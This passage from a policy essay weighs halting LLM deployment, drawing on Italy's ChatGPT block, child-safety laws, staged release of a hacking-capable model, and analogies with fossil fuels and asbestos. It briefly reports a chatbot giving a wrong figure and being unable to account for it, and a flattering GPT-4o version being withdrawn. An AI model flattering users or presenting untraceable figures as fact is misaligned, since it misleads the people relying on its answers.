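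In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) applied the method to about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% normally released a new version of some software on a given day. In Italy that share fell by half for the first two working days of the block and then recovered. But the study's broader measures of output did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

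Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain, expanded the sample to over 36,000 users and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They found no significant overall effect. Their figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9% in a user's chance of doing any productive work on a given day. Italian users did close fewer *issues*, the reports of bugs and other tasks on a project's to-do list.

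Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. They were more active, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023, so beginners may have been losing time on faulty answers, though Kreitmeir and Raschky say the tool may just have distracted them. "Less experienced" here means only that the programmer opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, so the group would include veterans who joined late.

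*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. In its sample of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period to study, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback.

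The longer study is more relevant to a moratorium, which would last for months at least. But a longer window makes it more likely that something else happened only in Italy. One public holiday is about 5% of the working days in four weeks, so a comparison like this has to allow for 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France.

In both studies, programmers could still use other tools, including GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that runs on OpenAI's technology. A general halt would have removed that too. The models have also improved greatly since then. A cautious estimate by He and colleagues for one company enthusiastic about AI implies that its developers' output would fall by about a third without it. Most firms would lose less, but 6.4% is probably too low an estimate of the loss from a halt today.

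Many Italians tried to get around the block with a *virtual private network* (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian search interest in VPNs, on Google's 0-to-100 index, rose by 52 points on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where users are, rose by about a tenth. These figures don't show how many people got through, because people who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid them.

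Investors seem to have taken the block more seriously than programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firms. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the firms were worth. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the block.

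A loss of 8.7% is far too large to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. A firm whose shares trade at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or a generally hostile government, or other news may have hit the same firms. The fall in share prices is better evidence about the cost of uncertainty than about the value of ChatGPT. A government that announced a halt without a criterion for ending it would create a great deal of uncertainty.

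Jeremy Bertomeu told WashU (2023) that the Garante had acted without consulting the people affected, and that regulators should always weigh costs and benefits. But the studies of the block measured hardly any of its possible benefits. Nobody checked whether Italian teenagers slept better or saw their friends more, though Zhao and colleagues later found that a two-week break from AI made people less lonely. The block also provides little evidence of what scientists could learn during a halt, because nobody used those four weeks to study the model.

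### The fine and the DeepSeek order

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for privacy violations around the launch of ChatGPT. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the wrong authority had imposed it. Under European privacy law, a company with a single base in the European Union answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland.

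PPC Land (2026) reported that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether the 2023 block was justified, but it makes a similar block harder to sustain. A national regulator can still order urgent measures for up to three months, but a longer halt based on privacy law would need the cooperation of the regulator in the company's chosen country.

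Regulators have sometimes achieved more by negotiating. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed with clearer notices, easier ways to object and technical safeguards.

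DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was less cooperative than OpenAI. When the Garante asked how it handled data in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, that European law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy, this time without an end date. The Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and existing users could still log in.

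A year later, DeepSeek agreed with a different Italian agency, the competition authority, to warn users in Italian that its chatbot makes things up. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that the warnings would appear to anyone with an Italian internet address. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum still described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market, so one agency was regulating the chatbot's warnings to Italians while another had forbidden DeepSeek to handle their data. DeepSeek also promised to reduce the chatbot's errors, although it said nobody could eliminate them. The competition authority accepted this, which suggests it wanted less harm and clearer warnings rather than a model that researchers could fully explain.

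### Limits for children

Most recent restrictions on recreational use apply only to minors. The companion service Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day in the meantime. The day before, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Adults could keep chatting, so the company had to work out which users were children, but it didn't have to explain how its models work.

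California's legislature tried something broader in 2025, passing a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Newsday (2025), because such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" for minors. His fear was reasonable, because nobody can yet guarantee what an LLM will never say, so a law that requires such a guarantee works as a ban. On the same day, Newsom signed a milder law that requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human.

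On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a stricter law, which OpenAI supported. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A company can comply with a time limit without being able to predict what its model will say, which may be one reason this law passed when the earlier bill failed.

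The same day, California enacted probably the closest thing to a real deployment moratorium. Senate Bill 867 imposes a four-year ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says researchers had found such toys talking in depth about sexually explicit topics. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), although the California Legislature lists the state's retailers' association among its opponents. Under the usual rule for California statutes, the ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it has not begun.

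The toy moratorium ends on a fixed date instead of when some criterion is met. Unless the legislature changes it, it will expire even if nobody has learned anything about how chatbots affect small children, and it will stay in force until then even if somebody proves next year that a particular teddy bear is harmless. The halt takes little away from families, since few depend on a talking bear and the same child can still use a chatbot on a parent's phone. That access also limits how much the law protects the child. The four years will be useful mainly if someone funds trials before they end.

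### Mythos and staged release

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. This was a *staged release*, in which a developer first gives a model to a few users and widens access later. Epoch AI (June 2026), in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model made flaws much easier to find in practice.

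The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", Anthropic, June 2026). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A safeguard like this has to recognise a dangerous request, but it can work without anyone knowing how the stronger model would have carried the request out.

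The selected organisations used the interval to look for flaws, and they found them much faster than anyone could fix them. "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported the security firm VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public list. By then, developers had fixed 217 flaws, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Some maintainers are volunteers, and two months is not long for them to sort through so many reports. A longer restriction might have allowed more repairs, but only if somebody had also paid for the work.

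Staged release is a more modest measure than a moratorium, and it has a clearer purpose. The first users had a defined task, and their work made the later release safer for everyone else. But Anthropic chose the organisations and decided when to stop, and it had no power over its competitors. "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates how far the hacking abilities of models anyone can download lag behind those of the best closed models. If that gap holds for Mythos, its abilities may already be available to download or will be soon. Even a very cautious company can therefore give defenders only a limited head start.

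### Which legal objections apply to use

In 2023 Brookings objected to a moratorium on training partly because no federal or state agency in the US had clear authority to order it. A halt on use has a firmer legal basis, since governments regularly forbid the sale of unsafe products. California's toy law shows that a legislature can do this for one kind of chatbot. But an agency acting alone would have more trouble. The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission relied on a general ban on unfair practices, and OpenAI would have gone to court if the agency had used that ban to try to shut down ChatGPT.

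The US Constitution would be a bigger obstacle to a halt on use than to a halt on training. Brookings noted that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information, and argued that it may also protect a company's right to train a model on lawfully collected data. A halt on use would restrict the first right more directly, because people read what chatbots write. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts may disagree. A narrow law about chatbots in children's toys is much more likely to survive a challenge than a law that stops adults from using chatbots.

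Brookings also argued that the government could hardly detect forbidden training, because training uses data and ordinary computing power. It expected officials to rely on companies to report themselves. This objection mostly doesn't apply to public chatbots, but it still applies to private use. An accounting firm running a model on its own computers would be about as hard to detect as a secret training run.

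Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a language model in use. Brookings worried about how to set a size limit for training. Deployment is hard to define because companies have built LLMs into search engines, word processors, phones and customer service. In Italy, the communications regulator considered DeepSeek a search engine under European law, but the competition authority had doubts. If a law named only chatbots, it would miss many other products, but covering every program with an LLM inside would switch off parts of ordinary office software.

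Brookings's "what next?" objection applies fully to a halt on use. Brookings predicted that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it and others to replace it, so companies couldn't plan. The toy law leaves room for the same argument in 2030. The Garante largely avoided it by publishing a list of conditions with dates, so OpenAI knew what to do and Italians could see whether it had done it.

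### What a government could switch off

A government can enforce a halt through the companies between a model and its users. The most important is the developer, if it runs the model on its own servers and wants to keep doing business in the country. OpenAI blocked Italian users within days of the order. If the developer refuses, the government can press Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, where most people get apps for their phones. It can also order internet providers to block a website or banks to refuse payments. US law has used payment blocking against illegal online gambling since 2006, but this would not stop people from using a free chatbot.

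People can evade these measures, but a block still changes what most people do. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell in Italy for weeks, even though anyone could have bought a VPN for a few euros. Recreational users would probably be easier to deter than programmers, since they are less likely to install special software to get access. The most attached users, such as someone in love with a companion chatbot, would be the most likely to get around a block and may also be at greatest risk.

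Open-weight models are the biggest gap in what a halt could reach. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If a halt closed ChatGPT and Claude but left open-weight models in circulation, a skilled user could therefore switch to one and lose very little quality. Some of the conversations the halt was meant to prevent would still happen, on models that nobody monitors and that have fewer safeguards.

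However, the strongest open models generally need far more memory than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent access from a company with suitable machines, which a government can close if it is in the country. Smaller models run on a good laptop but are weaker. A halt could probably stop most mass use of leading models, but not use by hobbyists, firms with their own servers, or customers of hosts abroad. It would therefore do a lot to reduce harms that depend on the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but little to prevent deliberate misuse by a few determined people.

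### Would a country acting alone fall behind?

Brookings warned that a US moratorium would not bind other countries, which would carry on and leave the US at a disadvantage. The argument combines two possible losses, the benefits of using AI and a country's position in making it. Italy has no leading developer, so a long halt there would mainly mean losing the benefits of use.

That cost depends on whether the country can catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that LLMs add half a percentage point a year to economic growth and that a country bans them for three years. By the end of the third year, its output is 1.5% lower than it would have been. If it then needs two years to catch up, the total one-off loss is about 3.75% of a year's output, or roughly €80 billion for Italy. But if companies and skilled workers leave during the halt and don't come back, the country could keep losing 1.5% every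 year. Nobody has observed a long halt, so the evidence doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

China offers some evidence about the second kind of falling behind, because it has stayed close to the leaders while requiring approval before public release. ChatGPT isn't available there, and since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Models that stay in the laboratory are exempt. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, had to wait until the end of that month to open its chatbot to everyone. Chinese companies nevertheless make the best open-weight models in the world. The rules partly serve censorship, and they delayed products for months rather than stopping them indefinitely, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a long halt.

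A halt on use would be much more expensive for the US. American developers get much of the money they spend on training from customers at home, and their foreign rivals would keep their own customers. Attackers in other countries would also go on using AI to find weaknesses in American software, so the exemption for research would have to cover defensive work like Project Glasswing, even though a bank protecting its own systems isn't doing scientific research.

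A country acting alone can also influence what happens elsewhere. OpenAI offered its new opt-out form to all of Europe, although only Italy had blocked it. This works when the company wants the market more than it dislikes the conditions, as OpenAI did and DeepSeek at first did not. Forms and notices are easy to provide, but if Italy had asked for a causal account of the weights, OpenAI could not have provided one and would probably have stayed out.

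How much a country gains from acting alone depends on whether the harm could start abroad. Italy could protect its own teenagers from companion chatbots without its neighbours' help, but it could not protect them from a disease that somebody engineered with a chatbot in another country.

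## The comparison with fossil fuels

Coal burned in one country warms all the others, so climate change is the standard example of a harm that no government can keep out by acting alone. Critics of AI have another reason to compare LLMs with fossil fuels. Coal, and later oil and gas, spread because they were extremely useful. By the time most people learned that burning them heats the planet, factories, towns and jobs depended on them, and companies with a great deal to lose were lobbying against limits. This is the best-known real case of the Collingridge dilemma. Critics argue that if LLMs carry a comparable harm that nobody has recognised yet, they should be held back now, while a halt would still cause fairly little disruption.

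The strength of the comparison depends on who knew what about fossil fuels, and how much fuel people had burned by then.

### What scientists knew, and when

In 1859 the Irish physicist John Tyndall passed heat radiation through a tube of gas and found that carbon dioxide (CO2) absorbs some of it. Sunlight passes through CO2 fairly freely, but much of the heat rising from the ground doesn't, so adding CO2 to the air warms the surface. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C, which is somewhat more than scientists expect today.

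Arrhenius wasn't worried about warming from burning coal and thought it would do good. *A history of estimating global CO2 emissions* (Andrew, 2018) traces his views to the geochemist Arvid Högbom, who estimated in 1894 that people were burning about 500 million tonnes of coal a year. Högbom believed that new limestone would remove the CO2 from the air. Ten years later coal use had nearly doubled, and Arrhenius concluded that industry might noticeably change the air within a few centuries. Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, also thought the warming would do good. He argued in 1938 that most of the CO2 was staying in the air and would hold off "the return of the deadly glaciers".

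In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess concluded that the oceans had absorbed most of the carbon dioxide released by burning fossil fuels. They still expected the amount in the air to rise by 20 to 40%, enough to reveal the effects on climate, "if any". Charles David Keeling began regular measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and within a few years they showed a steady rise. In a 1965 report to President Lyndon Johnson, Revelle, Keeling and others warned that the resulting changes in climate could be harmful. They suggested research into countermeasures, such as spreading reflective particles on the oceans, but did not suggest burning less fuel.

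The table lists these dates with emissions from Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition*, converted to tonnes of CO2. The last column shows the share of all emissions from 1751 to 2013 that people had released by the end of each year listed.

| Year | State of knowledge | Emissions that year, billion tonnes | Share already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | No known link between CO2 and warming | 0.2 | 0.3% |
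| 1859 | Tyndall finds that CO2 absorbs heat | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 1896 | Arrhenius estimates the warming | 1.5 | 3% |
| 1938 | Callendar argues that fuel is already warming the planet | 4.2 | 12% |
| 1958 | Keeling starts measuring | 8.5 | 20% |
| 1965 | Scientists report to the US president | 11.5 | 25% |
| 1977 | Exxon's scientists warn its managers | 18.4 | 38% |
| 1988 | James Hansen of NASA presents projections to Congress | 21.9 | 53% |

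Boden, Andres and Marland (2016), in *Global, Regional, and National Fossil-Fuel CO2 Emissions*, estimate the early figures from historical records of how much fuel each country produced. Nearly all emissions came from coal at first. Emissions rose about sevenfold from 1800 to 1850 and tenfold from 1850 to 1900, when coal still accounted for 96% of emissions from fuel. But the largest increases came much later. Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions* puts the annual total at 6 billion tonnes in 1950 and more than 20 billion in 1990, and the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion for this year. By the end of 1965, people had released just under a fifth of all emissions to date, including those since 2013.

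### Ignorance about the machine and ignorance about its effects

The first point of comparison is that people adopted both technologies without understanding them. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, compares AI to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, the physics that explains it. AI, too, is a product of "intuition and tinkering", and its makers don't really understand how it works.

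The parallel is accurate, but it doesn't support waiting until LLMs are understood. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of English mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on an engine's efficiency in 1824, and physicists had the main laws of thermodynamics by about 1850. A halt until scientists understood the steam engine would have ended nine years before Tyndall's experiment, and engineers would have resumed work without knowing that the engine's exhaust would warm the planet. Similarly, a researcher could explain exactly how a companion chatbot produces its words without learning how ten years of using it affects a teenager.

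Suppose coal use had been halted until scientists understood its effect on the climate. The halt would have ended in 1859 or 1896 if understanding required only a causal account, and in roughly the 1970s if it required reliable predictions of warming. Either way, coal use would have resumed just as scientists were finding out that it was harmful. Only a requirement to show that the harm was small would have kept the halt in place, because unlimited burning would never have met it. So anyone who takes fossil fuels as a warning should want the end of a halt to depend on harm rather than understanding.

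The history also gives mixed evidence on whether research can proceed without mass use. Tyndall revealed the mechanism of the harm in a laboratory with only a tube of gas and a source of heat, but scientists learned the size of the harm partly by watching it happen. Högbom's mistaken belief that limestone would soak up the CO2 was much harder to correct in a laboratory. Revelle and Suess could estimate how much the oceans absorbed by using carbon from fuel as a tracer, because fossil carbon is so old that its carbon-14, a radioactive form, has decayed. Keeling could measure a rise in CO2 only because people were burning enough fuel to cause one.

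### Knowledge without action

The most serious objection to the comparison is that governments did little with the science they had. More science in 1965 might have helped, but three-quarters of the emissions from 1751 to 2013 came after that year's report to President Johnson.

The oil industry also knew a good deal about global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 temperature projections, from 12 company memos and scientific papers dated 1977 to 2003, with the warming that followed. It classed a projection as accurate if the difference from the observed trend was within the margin of error. Depending on the counting method, 63% to 83% were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government models of the period.

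Wide margins of error make that test easier to pass, so Supran and colleagues also compared each projection with the assumption that temperatures would not change. On average, the projections reduced the error by at least two-thirds. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but the projections they tested were ExxonMobil's own. The company has denied misleading the public.

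In 2000, more than two decades after the first of these projections, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that "we do not now have a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change" to make reasonable predictions or justify drastic measures. This is close to the argument for a halt on LLMs, but Raymond used it to oppose restrictions. Waiting until we understand favours whichever side would otherwise have to change. A moratorium would put the burden of proof on the companies, which is its main attraction for supporters. But if a government allowed LLMs back after a few years and then found a problem, the companies could make the same argument against a second halt.

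Politicians don't need complete understanding to act, either. The Cambridge chapter quotes the political scientist Bentley Allan, who found that scientists got climate change onto the political agenda without removing the large uncertainties about its size and timing. They succeeded partly by presenting it as an uncertain but potentially catastrophic threat to security.

Supporters of a halt can reply that this political failure is exactly what they want to avoid. Politicians ignored the scientists in 1965 because the economy already ran on fossil fuels, and restricting the industry would have been far easier when it hardly existed. This reply bases the case for a halt on the difficulty of restricting an established industry instead of on ignorance about the technology.

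### How much of the failure was lock-in?

*Lock-in* means that people keep using a technology because so much else has adapted to it. The New Atlantis' *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors* uses the car as its example. In the mid-twentieth century, Americans rebuilt their cities around it, with motorways through the centres and houses far from the shops, and many later regretted the result. Someone who lives ten miles from the nearest supermarket still has to drive, even if she knows about the harms of driving.

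Recent events suggest that the lock-in to oil is strong. The war with Iran caused an energy shock in 2026, but the Global Carbon Project expects emissions from oil to fall by only 1.9% this year and total fossil emissions are likely to fall by 0.4%. Sixty-one years after the report to Johnson, the researchers don't yet see a lasting decline in fossil emissions.

However, lock-in explains less of the growth in emissions since 1965 than the comparison suggests. In Earth Policy Institute's data, industrial countries produced 78% of the world's fuel emissions that year. By 2013 their emissions were about 1.5 times as high, while those of all other countries had risen almost ninefold. China's alone had risen 18-fold. About four-fifths of the growth therefore came from countries that had used relatively little fossil fuel when the scientists wrote their report, and so were not yet locked in. These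 countries took up coal and oil after scientists published the warnings, because people wanted electricity and transport and had no alternative that was as cheap.

Better alternatives are now changing this. According to the Global Carbon Project, more solar and wind power and electric vehicles meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. If better alternatives would also reduce dependence on opaque LLMs, a government that fears this dependence should fund research into more transparent models. After a halt alone, people would still want the same services.

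LLM users are so far much less locked in than drivers. Italy went four weeks without ChatGPT, and when Zhao and colleagues asked volunteers to give up AI for two weeks, the volunteers worked about as many hours as before. A company can also switch models quickly, because they all accept ordinary text. But it still depends on having some LLM, just as a customer who changes coal merchants still depends on coal.

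Some signs suggest that this dependence is growing. At the company He and colleagues studied, for example, people reviewed a falling share of the code. Singh also warned Murray about "how ingrained these models might become", though there is still little evidence that this will happen. But if lock-in is the main worry, a halt would be easier to impose now than in ten years.

The lobbying also looks different. AI companies have fought some rules and supported others, including California's limits on how long children can talk to chatbots. But those limits cost OpenAI much less than a halt would, so its support for them is weak evidence of how it would respond to a halt.

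### Whether LLMs "work"

The third use of the comparison concerns what it means for a technology to work, and has little to do with ignorance. The New Republic's *Does Generative AI “Work”?* (2026), an essay by a climate campaigner, argues that fossil fuels work only in the narrowest sense. They deliver energy, but they also poison the air, heat the planet and sometimes fail when people most need them, as gas supplies did in the Texas freeze of 2021. By the same argument, generative AI produces convincing answers but makes the work subtly worse, in ways noticeable only to experts, who would have little need to ask it.

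The essayist tested this with a chart. A friend had said that Gemini and Claude could read the numbers off a graph, which would save an energy analyst much tedious work. The essayist plotted the yearly emissions of US power stations from known data, asked AI tools to turn the chart back into numbers, plotted those numbers, and repeated the process for a total of four rounds. By the end, some years were off by 8%, and the average shift was about 2%. The essayist fears that if everybody handles data this way, errors will build up and nobody will be able to trace them.

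How fast errors build up depends on their direction. If each reading is slightly wrong in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of readings. An average shift of 2% after four readings then means about 1% per reading, and it would take 100 readings to reach 10%. If the tool always errs in the same direction, each reading adds 0.5%, and the total reaches 10% after 20 readings. Few charts go through even four readings, because analysts can usually find the original data. The test also covers only one chart and doesn't compare the tool with a person doing the same job.

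People were reading numbers off charts, with some error, long before LLMs. Supran and colleagues digitised Exxon's old graphs to get the projections in them. Andrew used an online tool to take one set of emissions estimates from a 1970 graph, and wrote that this introduced some error. He later found a thesis with the original numbers and could substitute them because he had recorded where his figures came from. The strongest part of the essayist's complaint is the lack of such a record. When asked about the emissions of a type of gas turbine, Claude gave a plausible but wrong figure and, when questioned further, said it didn't know what calculation it had used, so a reader who copied the figure into a report would have nothing to check it against.

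A rule that analysts must name the source of every number would fix much of this without any progress in interpretability. A complete explanation of Claude's weights wouldn't correct the turbine figure. Useful products can also do harm their users don't pay for even when scientists understand the technology well, as they do with burning coal. Economists usually propose taxes, liability or limits on the harmful use, and the case for these doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain how the technology works. The New Republic's essayist doesn't call for halting the use of LLMs until they are understood, and ends by asking whether people want to be truthful.

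### What a ban in 1850 would have cost

Opponents of a moratorium can use the same comparison to argue against one. If a government had banned coal in 1850 because nobody knew what its smoke would do to the climate, it would have missed most of the industrial growth that followed. Average income worldwide is now more than ten times what it was then, and life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to over 70.

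Fossil fuels didn't cause all of that. Vaccines and better hygiene saved many lives, coal smoke shortened others, and the Cambridge chapter attributes Europe's economic take-off to colonies as well as coal. But the gains in health are hard to separate from the fuel. The sewers London built in the 1860s did much to end cholera in the city, and they depended on coal-fired engines to pump the sewage.

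Wood was the main substitute for coal as a source of heat. Suppose that coal is 75% carbon, that a tonne of it gives as much heat as two tonnes of dry wood, and that a hectare of managed woodland yields four tonnes a year. Replacing the coal the world burned in 1850 would have taken about 36 million hectares, roughly one and a half times the area of Great Britain. By 1896 it would have taken 12 times the area of Great Britain. A ban would have been bearable for a short while in 1850 and practically impossible half a century later. Supporters of a halt can fairly cite this as a reason to act early. But acting early would also have meant giving up the expansion between those dates, because the whole of it could not have happened on wood.

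With hindsight, the world did not need to stop using fossil fuels in 1850. Only 12% of the emissions from 1751 to 2013 had occurred by 1938. If the world had burned coal freely until then and afterwards moved to other energy sources as fast as it could, it would have avoided most of the warming and kept much of the growth. That would have required working alternatives, which industrial economies later developed with the help of fossil fuels. The best policy would have been to let people use coal, fund research into its effects, and act on the results, but governments did only the first two.

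Supporters can fairly reply that a moratorium is supposed to be temporary, so the proper comparison is with a pause in 1850, not a permanent ban. A ten-year pause would have delayed industrial growth by about a decade, which is a smaller loss, though still a heavy one for people who would have lived in poverty ten years longer. But the pause would have ended in 1860, just after Tyndall's discovery, and probably changed nothing, since scientists took almost another century to see the danger.

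The other reply is that chatbot use is growing much faster than emissions did. After 1850, emissions took 17 years to grow 2.4-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by the same factor in 17 months, from 500 million in April 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. User numbers don't measure harm, but a government that plans to watch for problems and correct them has far less time to do it. But researchers can also study chatbots faster than the climate, because a conversation has its effects in days or years rather than decades.

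### A gas that stays and a service that stops

CO2 does its damage by building up. In the formula that Supran and colleagues use, the extra warming effect, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, is

$$\Delta F = 5.35 \ln\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the amount of CO2 in the air at the start and *C* the amount later. A doubling adds about 3.7 watts. Yearly emissions don't appear in the formula at all, only the total that has accumulated. If everyone stopped burning fuel tomorrow, the plants and oceans would absorb part of the excess, but much of it would stay in the air for centuries. According to the Cambridge chapter, seas may go on rising for hundreds of thousands of years after emissions reach zero.

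A company can shut down an LLM that runs on its own servers, but no government could withdraw a year's emissions at any price. This is the clearest difference between the two cases, and it weakens the argument from option value. If OpenAI shut down ChatGPT tonight, the chatbot could not recommend a wrong dose of paracetamol to anyone tomorrow. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day.

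Supporters answer that dependence and open weights do accumulate. Dependence is real, but it resembles lock-in to cars more than CO2 in the air, because people can relearn a skill, usually in months or years, and a government can pay for the training.

Open weights resemble emissions more closely than chatbots do, because nobody can recall them. But some of the danger fades as people adapt. An old model is much less useful to a hacker once programmers have fixed the flaws it could find, whereas a tonne of CO2 from 1850 that is still in the air traps as much heat as a tonne emitted today. The danger fades less where defence is slow, as it might be against an engineered disease. The comparison with fossil fuels is therefore one more reason to restrict the publication of weights before restricting chatbots.

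### The electricity that AI uses

LLMs also contribute to climate change directly, because some of the electricity that data centres use comes from burning fossil fuels. People often confuse this direct effect with the analogy between LLMs and fossil fuels. Hansson, in *Is our embrace of AI naïve* (2026), an opinion piece in Physics World, complains that "no-one knows" what mechanism makes AI work, and a few lines later that AI already uses 5% of US electricity and may use 15% by 2028. Both complaints may be justified, but they call for different remedies. A model would need just as much power even if researchers could explain every weight in it, and running it entirely on solar energy would not help them explain it.

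The size of the problem is uncertain. The Cambridge chapter cites an estimate by the International Energy Agency that adding ChatGPT to all 9 billion daily web searches would take 10 terawatt-hours a year, the amount 1.5 million Europeans use. That is about 3 watt-hours per search, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 18 minutes. Agents use far more. The New Republic's essayist cites a software engineer whose coding agent used nearly as much electricity in a day as a household fridge. But AI may save energy elsewhere, for example by finding more efficient routes for aircraft, and the chapter concludes that nobody can yet calculate the net effect.

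On a KQED podcast, the economist Meghan Busse considers whether demand from AI will lock in decades of extra fossil fuel use or speed up investment in clean energy. A deployment moratorium would reduce that demand, but developers could keep training large models, which also uses a lot of power. A tax on emissions, or a rule that new data centres must pay for new clean power, would address fossil fuel use more directly and could leave ChatGPT running.

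## Other technologies adopted or halted before they were understood

Fossil fuels are only one case, and the conclusion depends largely on which case is chosen. Asbestos and leaded petrol went on killing people for decades after the first warnings, which supports holding new products back. But it took two decades for any government to let farmers grow Golden Rice, a crop designed to prevent blindness and death in children, and that delay is an argument for letting new products through. A fairer test would take a large set of technologies, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and count how often caution did more good than harm. Nobody seems to have done this, and the best-known collections of cases have problems too.

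### Asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral whose fibres resist fire. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and in 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, traces what followed. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths in 1906. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain limited the dust in factories from 1931 but had prosecuted only two offenders by 1968. Iceland banned asbestos in 1983, France in 1997 and Britain in 1999.

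Around 2000, researchers expected asbestos to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the European Union over the next 35 years. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. Greenpeace commissioned the study, but an earlier ban could plausibly have saved many lives because European asbestos imports didn't peak until the mid-1970s.

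Governments banned asbestos when scientists still didn't fully know how its fibres cause disease, so it is a good precedent for acting on evidence of harm without waiting for a causal explanation. It is a weaker precedent for a short halt followed by a trial, because the harm can take years to appear. When British officials examined 363 asbestos workers around 1930, they found scarred lungs in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job but in none of those with less than four. A government that had allowed a careful four-year trial would probably have concluded that asbestos was safe.

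Gee and Greenberg describe a further problem, which they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases took 10 to 40 years to appear, and by then factories had usually reduced the dust, so their owners could say that the figures reflected past conditions. AI companies can make the same argument after a few months. A two-year study of a chatbot's effects on teenagers will describe a model that few people still use, and the company may be right that the new one is better.

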